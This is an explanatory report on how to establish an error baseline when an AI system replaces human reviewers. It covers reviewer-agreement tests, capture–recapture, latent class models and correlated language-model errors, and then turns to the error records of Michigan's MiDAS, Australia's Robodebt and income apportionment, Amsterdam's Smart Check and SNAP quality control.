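The physicians who audited Penda's clinics often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. For many diagnoses, a biopsy or the later course of the illness could in principle have settled the matter. No such evidence can settle how many value-for-money points a bid for a government contract deserves, or whether a research proposal should have won a grant. Even if the winning supplier does a poor job, nobody learns whether a losing one would have done better. Asking more experts doesn't necessarily help. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of language models on German law, several legal experts graded the same answers, and their highest and lowest marks for an answer were 23.9 points apart on average, a gap of several grades.

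Disagreement between reviewers gives a minimum error rate for the old process. If two reviewers reach opposite decisions on the same application, and one of the decisions is right, the other must be wrong. Two reviewers who disagree on 20% of yes-or-no decisions therefore have an average error rate of at least 10%. Their real average could be much higher, because they may both be wrong about applications on which they agree.

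Researchers who can't count errors usually measure how well reviewers agree or how stable their answers are. They can also use statistical models to infer error rates from the pattern of disagreement.

### Agreement between reviewers

A common test is to replace one human reviewer with an AI system and check whether the group still agrees as much as before. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains how this works. Three people label the same items, and a researcher calculates a score for their agreement. The researcher then replaces one person's labels with the machine's and recalculates the score. If the score hardly changes, the machine may be a reasonable substitute.

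Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a pass-or-fail test. They leave out each human in turn and check whether the AI's labels or that person's are closer to those of the remaining people. The AI gets a small margin in its favor because it is cheaper, and it passes if it beats at least half the humans. The test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 examples. In nine of the ten datasets they tried, at least one language model passed with some set of instructions.

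That version works only if the same people label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test* and tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the combinations with standard instructions and in 47% with the best instructions for each.

The non-inferiority margin set by Omar and colleagues allows the AI to increase disagreement by up to 10%. Their agreement score, like kappa, is 1 when agreement is perfect. If humans score 0.9, their disagreement is 0.1, and the score of the group that includes the AI can fall only to 0.89. If humans score 0.6, it can fall to 0.56. Omar and colleagues designed the margin this way because people naturally agree less on subjective tasks. But people also agree less when they are careless, so the test allows the AI to add more disagreement when the old process was careless. Omar and colleagues recommend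 the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

The result can also depend on whether people or language models wrote the material. In *BenGER*, one AI grader passed Calderon and colleagues' test against an expert's marks on answers written by people, but failed it on answers written by language models. An office that tested an AI reviewer on older bids might therefore get a different result if it repeated the test after suppliers began writing their bids with AI.

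Searching for the best set-up can make an AI look better than it is. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of essay scoring, reports that on most of 103 scoring criteria, at least one combination of model and instructions could replace one human rater. Researchers who try many combinations will find some that raise agreement by luck, so they need to test the best one again on new essays.

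All of these tests use what the human reviewers agree on as a substitute for the right answer, so an AI has to repeat their shared mistakes to score well.

### Stability under repetition

Evaluators can also give a system the same case several times and check whether its answer changes. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small language models by having them score the same set of answers three times. One model gave the same score every time for 97.3% of the answers, and the other for 92.3%. But the more consistent model's scores were further from human scores, and on mathematics they were almost uncorrelated with the human ones.

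Developers can also make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. A language model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI essay scoring, found that temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the model. Lowering it made the scores more repeatable but hardly changed how harsh or lenient they were. The study concludes that repeating the scoring "sharpens a biased estimate".

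Changing something irrelevant is a harder test than repetition. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 16 language models that judged which of two answers was better. On a difficult set of questions, the models' average test–retest reliability was 0.91. But GPT-4o-mini changed its choice 38% of the time when the two answers swapped places. Several models became less stable on the harder questions, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more stable.

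If one bid is better, a model that picks a different bid when the order changes must have been wrong at least once. Stability is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since a reviewer who gave every bid three points out of five would be perfectly stable.

### Estimating the errors that two readers both missed

Some errors are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a wrong total or a missing insurance certificate in a long bid. For these, two readers can estimate how many errors neither of them found. The method, called capture–recapture, is best known from counting wild animals, and *Context Engineering* (2026) traces its use in software inspection. It requires only three numbers, which *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) lists as each reader's count of errors and the number that both found:

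estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both

Suppose a set of old files contains 100 errors, and two readers, A and B, each find 80 of them. If they err independently, B will find about 80% of A's 80 errors, or 64. An office that doesn't know the total can estimate it from this overlap. B found 64 of A's 80 errors, which suggests that B finds 80% of all errors. Since B found 80 errors, the estimated total is 80 / 0.8, or 100.

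Now suppose the readers have similar training and tend to overlook the same things. Each still finds 80 errors, but they have 72 in common.

| | Independent readers | Readers with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 100 | 100 |
| Found by each reader | 80 | 80 |
| Found by both | 64 | 72 |
| Found by at least one | 96 | 88 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 89 |
| Estimated number still hidden | 4 | 1 |
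| Actual number still hidden | 4 | 12 |

If the readers shared blind spots, the office would conclude that it had found nearly every error when it had missed 12, because the greater overlap looks like a sign of thoroughness. If the readers looked for different things, the overlap would be smaller and the estimate too high. With only 60 errors in common, the estimate would be 107.

More readers help, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four. But extra readers can't find an error that left no trace in the file, such as a question the caseworker forgot to ask.

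The method can still provide a baseline after the old process has ended, as long as the files survive. If the readers tend to miss the same errors, the estimate will be too low, which makes the old process look better than it was. If the new system makes fewer errors than that estimate, the developer can therefore claim fairly safely that it is an improvement, provided someone has counted the new system's errors more completely. Using the same two readers for both processes is riskier. They may catch a tired clerk's slips but miss a language model's fluent, false statements, which would make the new system look better than it is.

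### Inferring error rates from disagreement

Capture–recapture doesn't work if people still disagree about whether something is an error after someone has pointed it out. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, developed a method for this case. One of their concerns was that researchers overstate a computer's errors when they treat a doctor's diagnosis as correct.

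Hui and Walter's method requires two tests and two groups of people, with illness more common in one group than the other. Everyone takes both tests. Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district and a sanatorium.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Positive on both tests | 14 | 887 |
| Positive on Mantoux only | 4 | 31 |
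| Positive on Tine only | 9 | 37 |
| Negative on both tests | 528 | 367 |

Few people in the school district had tuberculosis, so most of the nine who tested positive only on the Tine test were probably false alarms. They were 1.7% of the 537 people there with a negative Mantoux result, which gives a rough false alarm rate. Most people in the sanatorium had tuberculosis, so the 31 who tested positive only on the Mantoux test were mostly cases that the Tine test missed. They were 3.4% of the 918 people there with a positive Mantoux result.

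The full method corrects these rough figures by solving for six unknowns at once: the share of ill people in each group, and each test's rates of false alarms and missed cases. The two groups provide just enough data, because each gives three independent numbers (the fourth follows from the total). Hui and Walter estimated that the Tine test missed 3.1% of cases and raised false alarms for 1.6% of healthy people. The first estimate was close to the 3.3% of cases the test had missed among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture.

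A procurement office could in principle do the same with a human and an AI reviewer, using bids from two departments, one of which gets more unsuitable bids. It would have to assume that each reviewer's error rates were the same in both departments and that the two reviewers' errors were independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a study of livestock tests, explains that independence means one test's result would tell you nothing more about the other's if you already knew whether the animal was infected. For the reviewers, this means that if a bid deserves to pass, the AI must be no more likely to reject it when the human has rejected it. That assumption fails if some bids are confusing to both reviewers.

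Researchers have used the method on criminal trials, where the right answer is often unknown. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes an analysis of 411 American burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s in which both the jury and the judge gave a verdict. Juries acquitted an estimated 19% of guilty defendants and judges only 1%. Judges convicted an estimated 0% of innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so this figure is almost worthless. Spencer adds that "guilty" could mean that the defendant did it or that the prosecution proved it. The data don't determine which of these the model measures.

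Models of this kind also tend to underestimate errors. Spencer cites a study of three hearing tests, taken by 666 people, that researchers could check against a more reliable test. The first test's false alarm rate was 12.9% according to a model that used only the three tests, but 40.1% when checked against the more reliable one. The model underestimated both kinds of error for all three tests. Spencer explains that, under fairly common conditions, such a model in effect sorts people into whichever two hidden groups make the tests' errors smallest. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), the source of the hearing example, states that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when the tests' errors aren't independent.

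Statistical checks often miss this problem. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A widely used check identified the right pair only 12% of the time, and 65% of the time it wrongly suggested that the other two were linked. The latent class model tended to overestimate how many ill patients the linked tests detected and to underestimate how well the other tests cleared healthy people.

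In a comparison of people with AI, this bias could favour either side. If two reviewers from the same office make the same mistakes, a statistical model is likely to overrate them and underrate an AI that makes different ones. A developer who used two language models and one human would risk overrating the language models and underrating the human.

### Blind spots that language models share

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so replacing old models with better ones may reduce errors but make the remaining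 ones harder to catch by comparing models.

Newer results support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and Claude. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

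Agreement among several AI reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Using one AI to grade another has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that an AI grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

These studies compare models with one another, so they don't show how often an AI misses the same errors as a human reviewer. A human and an AI may well miss different errors, which would be a good reason to use both. But they would then disagree more often, which would lower the AI's score on an agreement test.

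### The MARIA framework

MARIA, the CSIRO framework for measuring marginal risk, combines agreement and stability with other measures that don't require knowing the right answer. Chen and colleagues group them under three headings.

| Measure | What evaluators check | Why a good result may not mean fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Whether answers stay the same when evaluators repeat, reword or reorder the input | A system can be wrong in the same way every time |
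| Capability | Benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost | Benchmarks may not resemble the job, and people may share mistakes |
| Interaction dominance | Which system wins structured games, such as persuading an opponent or predicting its next move | A persuasive system may be persuasive about the wrong answer |

Capability is an awkward measure of risk. Chen and colleagues assume that a more capable system could also do more harm if nobody controls it, so a higher score could count for or against the new system. The games also seem better suited to comparing two AI systems than to comparing an AI with the people it replaces, because Chen and colleagues envisage running thousands of matches in parallel, which office staff can't do.

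Under the framework, one system beats another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. If the results are mixed, evaluators must call the two systems incomparable. But evaluators choose the measures, so they could avoid a mixed result by leaving out one on which the AI does badly. Requiring them to choose before they see any results would prevent this.

Chen and colleagues tried the first half of the framework at an organisation that assesses written applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their overall scores differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The researchers tested the effect of replacing one of the two with an AI. Both the AI and the humans gave stable scores when they repeated their assessments, but at systematically different levels. Agreement between a human and the AI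 was moderate and generally lower than between two humans. The researchers also saw signs of a mild shift in favour of large suppliers.

The AI saved reviewers time. Under the framework's rule, lower agreement combined with faster reviews would make the two processes incomparable. Chen and colleagues didn't reach a verdict because they left the steps for combining the results to later work.

### The government tender study

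Lee and colleagues, who include several of MARIA's developers, built on the framework to write a safety case for a similar system. A government normally had two people score each tender (a supplier's bid for a contract). In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them. The developers gave it the tender and the scoring rules but didn't train it on past decisions, because learning to copy earlier reviewers would have artificially increased how often it agreed with them.

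The researchers prepared 200 synthetic tenders and had pairs of two humans and pairs of a human and the AI score them independently. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the human-AI pairs 2.8%, both below the 5% limit the researchers had set. They concluded that the new process was "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one and that the government could adopt it safely.

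The figures don't support that conclusion, mainly because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Suppose ten of the 200 tenders lack a compulsory insurance certificate and neither human notices. The humans disagree about six other tenders, so their inconsistency is 3%. An AI that spots all ten missing certificates and disagrees with its human partner on the same six tenders has an inconsistency of 8% and fails. An AI that overlooks all ten and disagrees on only five tenders has an inconsistency of 2.5% and passes.

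The 5% limit is also higher than the old rate, so a pair that was inconsistent 4.9% of the time would pass despite disagreeing over 60% more often than the two humans. Lee and colleagues obscure this by using the same symbol for two quantities. In their general method, the symbol stands for the gap between the new process and the old one, which has to stay within a margin, but in the tender study it stands for the new process's own rate, 2.8%. Comparing that rate with 5% tests an absolute claim about inconsistency, whereas the claim in the safety case is comparative.

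The sample was too small for either claim. If each tender counts once, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 2.8% in 200 runs from about 1.3% to 6.1%, which includes rates above the limit. The gap of 0.2 percentage points between the two pairs is less than half a tender. Since 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, the researchers presumably averaged over several scores for each tender. That would narrow the interval, but less than the same number of independent scores would, because scores for the same tender tend to be correlated. Lee and colleagues report that their statistical analysis confirmed with 95% confidence that the rate was below 5%. Even if the rate was below 5%, it could still have been higher than the humans' 3.0%.

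In everyday use, the AI's assessment is also meant to help the remaining human reviewer, but a reviewer who reads it before scoring may go along with it. Inconsistency would then fall and fewer tenders would go to a third person, but the decisions would be no better. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-assessment tool that avoids this by making reviewers finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's.

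MARIA's finding of lower agreement between humans and AI could be compatible with the 2.8%, though the two seem to conflict, because a human and an AI may often differ by half a point but rarely by enough to change a decision. An office that reports only large differences would miss a small, steady shift in scores, which could still change who wins a close contest.

### Why the researchers accept these limits

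Both groups assume that the old process was tolerable. Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can establish whether past scores were correct, since even the final outcomes depend on policy and context. They add that people who run the existing process may resist any evaluation that questions it. Because expert checks are expensive, Chen and colleagues would save them for critical cases where the human and the AI disagree. Lee and colleagues saw no need to argue separately that two human reviewers were a suitable comparator, because the government's procurement rules had already accepted them.

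These are good reasons not to demand proof of accuracy that nobody could provide. But a government may have accepted two reviewers because they were practical and hard to bribe, without knowing how accurate they were. Staff resistance makes an audit harder to arrange but doesn't make its result unknowable. Checking only disagreements can show which reviewer is right more often, as with the county office's 60 disputed cases, but it can't reveal the mistakes they share.

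Parts of a tender assessment also have right answers. Someone can check whether a certificate is missing, whether the prices add up and whether a bid gets the same score under a different company name. An office could measure errors on those parts directly and use agreement only for matters of judgement.

### Claims that agreement can support

With a large enough sample, an office can claim that replacing one reviewer with an AI does not increase disagreement by more than a stated margin. This matters because disagreements take time to resolve and determine how often a third reviewer steps in. If human pairs and human-AI pairs both disagree about 3% of the time, and each kind of pair scores a separate set of tenders, the office would need about 2,200 tenders in each set to measure the difference to within one percentage point. It could also report how stable each reviewer's answers are and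 whether the AI's scores shift contracts towards certain suppliers.

The office can't use any of this to claim that the new process makes fewer mistakes. If the humans' 3.0% inconsistency came from conflicting yes-or-no decisions, the office knows only that the two reviewers' average error rate was at least 1.5%. The AI's error rate could be above or below theirs.

Statistical models can support somewhat stronger claims if their assumptions are plausible. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independent errors was still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. So even a rough model may be fairer to an AI than treating the old reviewers' decisions as correct.

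A few verified answers can make such models much more reliable. According to the US health research agency NIH, the statisticians Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 that models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the data almost equally well yet give different error rates. They later added a reliable answer for a small share of the cases, and the estimates then hardly depended on those assumptions. A procurement office might do this by paying a panel to investigate a few dozen randomly chosen tenders in depth, including some on which the human and the AI agreed.

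## Government decisions: errors found by courts, appeals and audits

The tender study had to rely on agreement between reviewers because a supplier's tender has no correct score. A welfare payment usually does have a correct amount, because the law sets out how to calculate it, but a wrong amount is only one kind of error. Suppose a benefits office demands $500 from a former claimant. The amount is wrong if she owes only $200. The method is unlawful if the office guessed her income when the law required it to find out. The procedure is unfair if the office wrote to an old address and took her tax refund before she knew about the demand.

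An office can make any one of these errors without the others. It may guess someone's income and happen to be right, or calculate every debt correctly and still give people no chance to reply. So if an agency claims its software makes fewer errors than its staff did, it has to say which kinds it counted.

### Appeals and Michigan's fraud findings

The number of successful appeals is usually the easiest record of past errors to find. But many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal, because they don't notice the mistake, don't understand the letter or miss the deadline. People who receive too much money have no reason to appeal.

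A count of successful appeals leaves out wrong decisions that nobody appealed. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people claiming unemployment benefit. Until August 2015, the system could find someone guilty of fraud and impose a penalty without any staff member looking at the case. The state later reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

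Poor notice helped to hide wrongful fraud findings. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) describes a state audit that found the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. An agency that notifies people badly will receive fewer appeals, so it may look more accurate.

People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Open Minds reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. The other 92% of findings failed, compared with about 70% among people who had not appealed, so applying the 92% to everyone would overstate the error rate.

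The share of findings that the state reversed also depended on how much staff had been involved.

| Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 93% |
| Flagged by the computer, with some staff involvement (14,454 cases) | 47.5% |
| Final review of people who had not appealed (more than 62,000 cases) | About 70% |

The first figure comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The computer had also picked out the cases behind the 47.5% figure, so that figure is not the staff's own error rate. Neither figure measures how often staff made false accusations before MiDAS existed.

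No published figure for that earlier rate seems to exist. In a history of the system, the University of Michigan (2024) says state auditors had found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The best-documented errors are therefore missed overpayments under the old process and accusations against innocent people under MiDAS. A full comparison would need the rates of both errors for both processes.

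The missing baseline hardly matters when judging false accusations alone. MiDAS would have been an improvement only if more than 93% of the fraud findings that staff made without it were wrong, which is very hard to believe. However, a reversed fraud finding does not prove that the person received the right amount, because people can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

In 72% of the reversals among cases with some staff involvement, the agency had averaged quarterly wages. This is a serious mistake when people are moving in and out of work. If someone earns $6,000 in six weeks and then loses the job, averaging over the 13-week quarter makes it look as if they earned about $460 every week, including the weeks when they had no wages and were claiming benefits.

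### How Robodebt turned annual income into debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated debt-collection scheme, which became known as Robodebt, that misused annual income figures. Social security law based most of the affected benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often the full year.

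The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted so long. The Royal Commission described the process in roughly these steps:

1. The system compared the income that an employer had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had declared while on benefit.
2. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation online.
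3. If the person didn't reply, gave no acceptable explanation or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight using the averaged income and treated any excess as a debt.
5. The department demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty.

A hypothetical casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and has no work for the other half. She claims benefit only when she has no work, and declares everything correctly. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

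| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income over the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Income in each of 13 fortnights at work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income in each of 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight on benefit | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment over the year | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of A$5,850, and a 10% penalty raises it to A$6,435. Confirming that she earned A$26,000 that year would not help, because that figure is correct and the error comes from averaging it. The Royal Commission found that people who confirmed their annual income online received no warning that the system would average it.

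Averaging can also understate a real overpayment. If someone on benefit all year concealed A$2,000 of earnings in each of two fortnights, the true overpayment under the same rules would be A$1,000, but averaging would produce a figure of A$700.

These problems were easy to foresee because many people claim benefits when their work is irregular. Professor Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the Royal Commission, had warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

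In November 2019 the government conceded a court case brought by a recipient, Ms Amato. The judge found "no probative material" to support the assumption that Ms Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight, as The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported. The Federal Court of Australia extended that conclusion to a class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), declaring debts invalid if they rested solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had probably earned a constant income.

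### What staff did before automation

Staff had compared benefit records with tax data for years before Robodebt, and had sometimes used averaging themselves. The Royal Commission identified several differences between their methods and Robodebt's.

| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 20,000 a year, with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment | 866,857 discrepancies planned from three financial years |
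| Use of the employer's figure | A reason to investigate | Enough to raise a debt |
| Gathering evidence | An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required details from employers | The person had to disprove the figure, sometimes five years later |
| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement that it reflected their actual income | Automatic if the department had not accepted other evidence |
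| Staff involvement | An officer handled each review | As little as possible |

The new demands for evidence were difficult to meet because the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department also left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a long-serving employee complained that staff were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence the person or employer had already supplied. The department publicly called the employee's claims incorrect, although it had recognised the need to add a manual check.

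The Royal Commission's overview describes the old reviews in some detail but gives no error rate for them. Even if staff had measured one, it would have been a poor baseline for most of the new cases. Staff had picked the files most likely to contain an overpayment, and the commission thought that those files had probably already yielded most of the money. If officers had been right about, say, 90% of the debts they found in those files, that figure would be little help in estimating how often they would have been right about the hundreds of thousands of smaller discrepancies that staff had chosen not to pursue.

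By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notifications a week, about the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. At that pace, it would handle about 50 times as many cases a year, so even if the error rate per case had halved, the number of errors would have risen about 25-fold.

### What officials claimed about accuracy

Officials defended Robodebt mainly as a continuation of past practice. The proposal Cabinet approved in March 2015 promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". It did not mention income averaging, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth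 Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

When the press reported wrong debts in early 2017, ministers and departments again said that the system had not changed. The Royal Commission called this a falsehood. Staff had used averaging occasionally, but the system now used it by default, and the department had largely removed the officers who could notice when it was wrong. Even if the system had not changed, that would not have shown that the debts were accurate, because nobody had established how accurate the earlier ones were.

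The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. That conclusion depended heavily on the qualification about available information. If the only available information is that the casual worker earned A$26,000 in a year, the system's rules produce a debt of A$5,850, even though the whole amount is wrong.

The department had better evidence from its own pilots in 2015, in which only about 40% of people made contact after receiving a letter. The Royal Commission concluded that if the full scheme went the same way, 60% of its 866,857 planned reviews, or more than half a million, would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. These percentages measure how often the system averaged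 income, not how often the result was wrong, but they should have prompted someone to check. Senior staff instead judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much money it saved.

Appeals didn't correct the problem either. Debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so people had little idea what to challenge. Some appealed anyway, and several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The department corrected the individual cases but did not appeal to have the legal question settled, and it kept averaging other people's income.

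### Refunds and the 2026 settlement

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. These totals cover everything the government claimed or collected using an unlawful method, including any amounts people did owe.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes some people in the class action whose debts the department recalculated without averaging their income. For one group, the new debt was smaller than the amount the government had already collected. For another, it was as large or larger, so the government had used an unlawful method but had not collected too much. The government cancelled the averaged debts instead of recalculating all of them, so nobody knows how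 common each result would have been.

In 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. On 23 June 2026 it approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence about what officials knew. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people have registered. They can generally take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their category, or apply for an individual assessment, which may bring more. The court expects the last payments by July 2028.

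The settlement also covers some relatives of people whose deaths Robodebt contributed to, if the relatives developed a psychiatric illness as a result. A count of wrong debts or wrongly collected dollars would leave out this kind of harm.

### Income apportionment, an old method that turned out to be unlawful

The department would have had another problem if it had tried to measure Robodebt against its staff's calculations. For decades the government had used income apportionment, a generally unlawful method, to work out many of its debts. Officials did not disclose this to the Ombudsman until 2023.

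Employers' pay periods often didn't match the fortnights used for benefits. Suppose a payslip shows A$700 for two weeks, the first in one benefit fortnight and the second in the next. Even if the worker did every shift in the first week, apportionment would assign A$350 to each fortnight. The law at the time required the agency to count income in the fortnight when the person "first earned, derived or received" it.

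Apportionment resembled Robodebt's averaging, but it generally spread income over a much shorter period. Ombudsman Iain Anderson said the two issues were unrelated, according to AAP's *Welfare debts miscalculated by federal departments*. Apportionment ran from the early 1990s until December 2020, when a change in the law made income easier to assess.

Ordinary checks could easily have missed the mistake, because a second officer who reworked a debt by the same method would have got the same answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had even investigated complaints from some of the affected people before the agencies disclosed the problem in February 2023. The Robodebt-era officers who obtained payslips probably used apportionment too, so a baseline that treated their calculations as correct would have relied on an unlawful method.

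Estimates of the problem's size grew sharply. In its first investigation, published in August 2023, the Ombudsman's office reported that the welfare agency, Services Australia, had paused about 13,000 debt reviews and identified 87,000 other files that might be affected. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution of Income Apportionment* (2025) put the number of potentially affected debts at around 5.5 million, held by about 3 million people and worth A$4.4 billion. The estimates cover different sets of cases, so they don't measure growth in the problem, but they show how little the agencies knew at first about a method they had used for almost 30 years.

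The 5.5 million "potentially affected" amounts may not all have been wrong, because apportionment could make a debt too high or too low, or leave it unchanged if the person had worked regular hours. The agencies were still dealing with the consequences when Anderson published a second report, *Accountability in Action* (2023).

In many cases the evidence needed for a correct calculation no longer existed. The Federal Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2025) concerned a young man who had under-reported his income in 2014 and 2015. For some of his pay, nobody could establish which of two fortnights he had earned it in. He argued that the government should ignore that income, but the court allowed the government to count it in the fortnight he received it, which left him with a debt of A$806.16. The ruling gave officials a lawful way to calculate such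 debts without knowing when the income was earned.

The government then decided not to recalculate the old debts. Austaxpolicy's *Australian Government to waive 1.2 million welfare debts* explains that the government wanted to avoid the significant cost of recalculating potentially millions of them. On 5 December 2025, a law came into force that made the past use of apportionment valid. According to Services Australia (2026), people may still have to repay these debts.

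In return, people can apply for a payment for each eligible debt from September 2003 to December 2020. TasCOSS's *Australian Government* lists payments equal to the debt for debts below A$200, A$200 for debts of A$200 to A$1,999, A$400 for debts of A$2,000 to A$4,999, and A$600 for larger debts. The average potentially affected debt is about A$800, so a typical payment would be A$200. Applications opened on 30 January 2026 and close on 29 January 2027.

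People convicted of fraud over their debts can't get the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had warned in its *Submission Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment Technical Changes No.2 Bill 2025* that the proposed law did not appear to address people with criminal convictions over invalidly calculated debts.

The new law also changed the error rate of the old process, although the calculations stayed the same. An auditor checking these debts against the law would have counted them as unlawful before 5 December 2025 and as valid afterwards. An agency that uses such debts as a baseline therefore has to state which version of the law it applied, and whether it also checked what people actually earned.

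### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its system on real applications before adopting it. In 2021 the city began an experiment to find out whether AI could help detect welfare fraud fairly. It developed a model, Smart Check, that used 15 pieces of information to select applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city trained the model on past cases, and an employee checked the applications it flagged.

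Past cases like these have the selective labels problem, because nobody knows what staff would have found in the applications they didn't investigate. If staff investigated migrants more readily than other people, they would have found more of the migrants' mistakes, and a model could learn to treat migrants as a higher risk.

Early versions of Smart Check wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others, according to The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. In response, developers reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence over the model than others. Before the pilot, the city listed equal treatment among the model's advantages, based on tests of characteristics such as age, nationality and country of birth.

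In the 2023 pilot on live applications, Smart Check showed a new bias against Dutch nationals and women, according to The Digital Speaker, which adds that caseworkers were similarly biased. A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* examined the model and the city's data. A summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund confirms that bias against women remained, and that the city abandoned the system after concluding it was neither fair nor effective enough.

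Reweighting can balance a model's mistakes between groups on old applications without balancing them on new ones, because the applicants may differ. Amsterdam discovered this while staff were still deciding applications. If it had relied on the earlier tests, it would have introduced a system whose bias had shifted from one group to another. It could have missed that shift if it had compared only the total number of wrongful flags with the number from caseworkers.

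### How US food assistance measures its errors

SNAP, the US food assistance program, has the kind of error record that Michigan's unemployment agency and Robodebt's managers lacked. Each month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits and re-check their cases, so reviewers can find errors that nobody complained about, including overpayments.

Reviewers work out how much each household should have received in one month and compare that with what it did receive. Federal reviewers check some of the cases again, and if they disagree with a state's finding, they correct it or send it back (USDA, 2023). Statisticians combine the state and federal findings to estimate each state's error rate, so a state can't lower its rate simply by having lenient reviewers.

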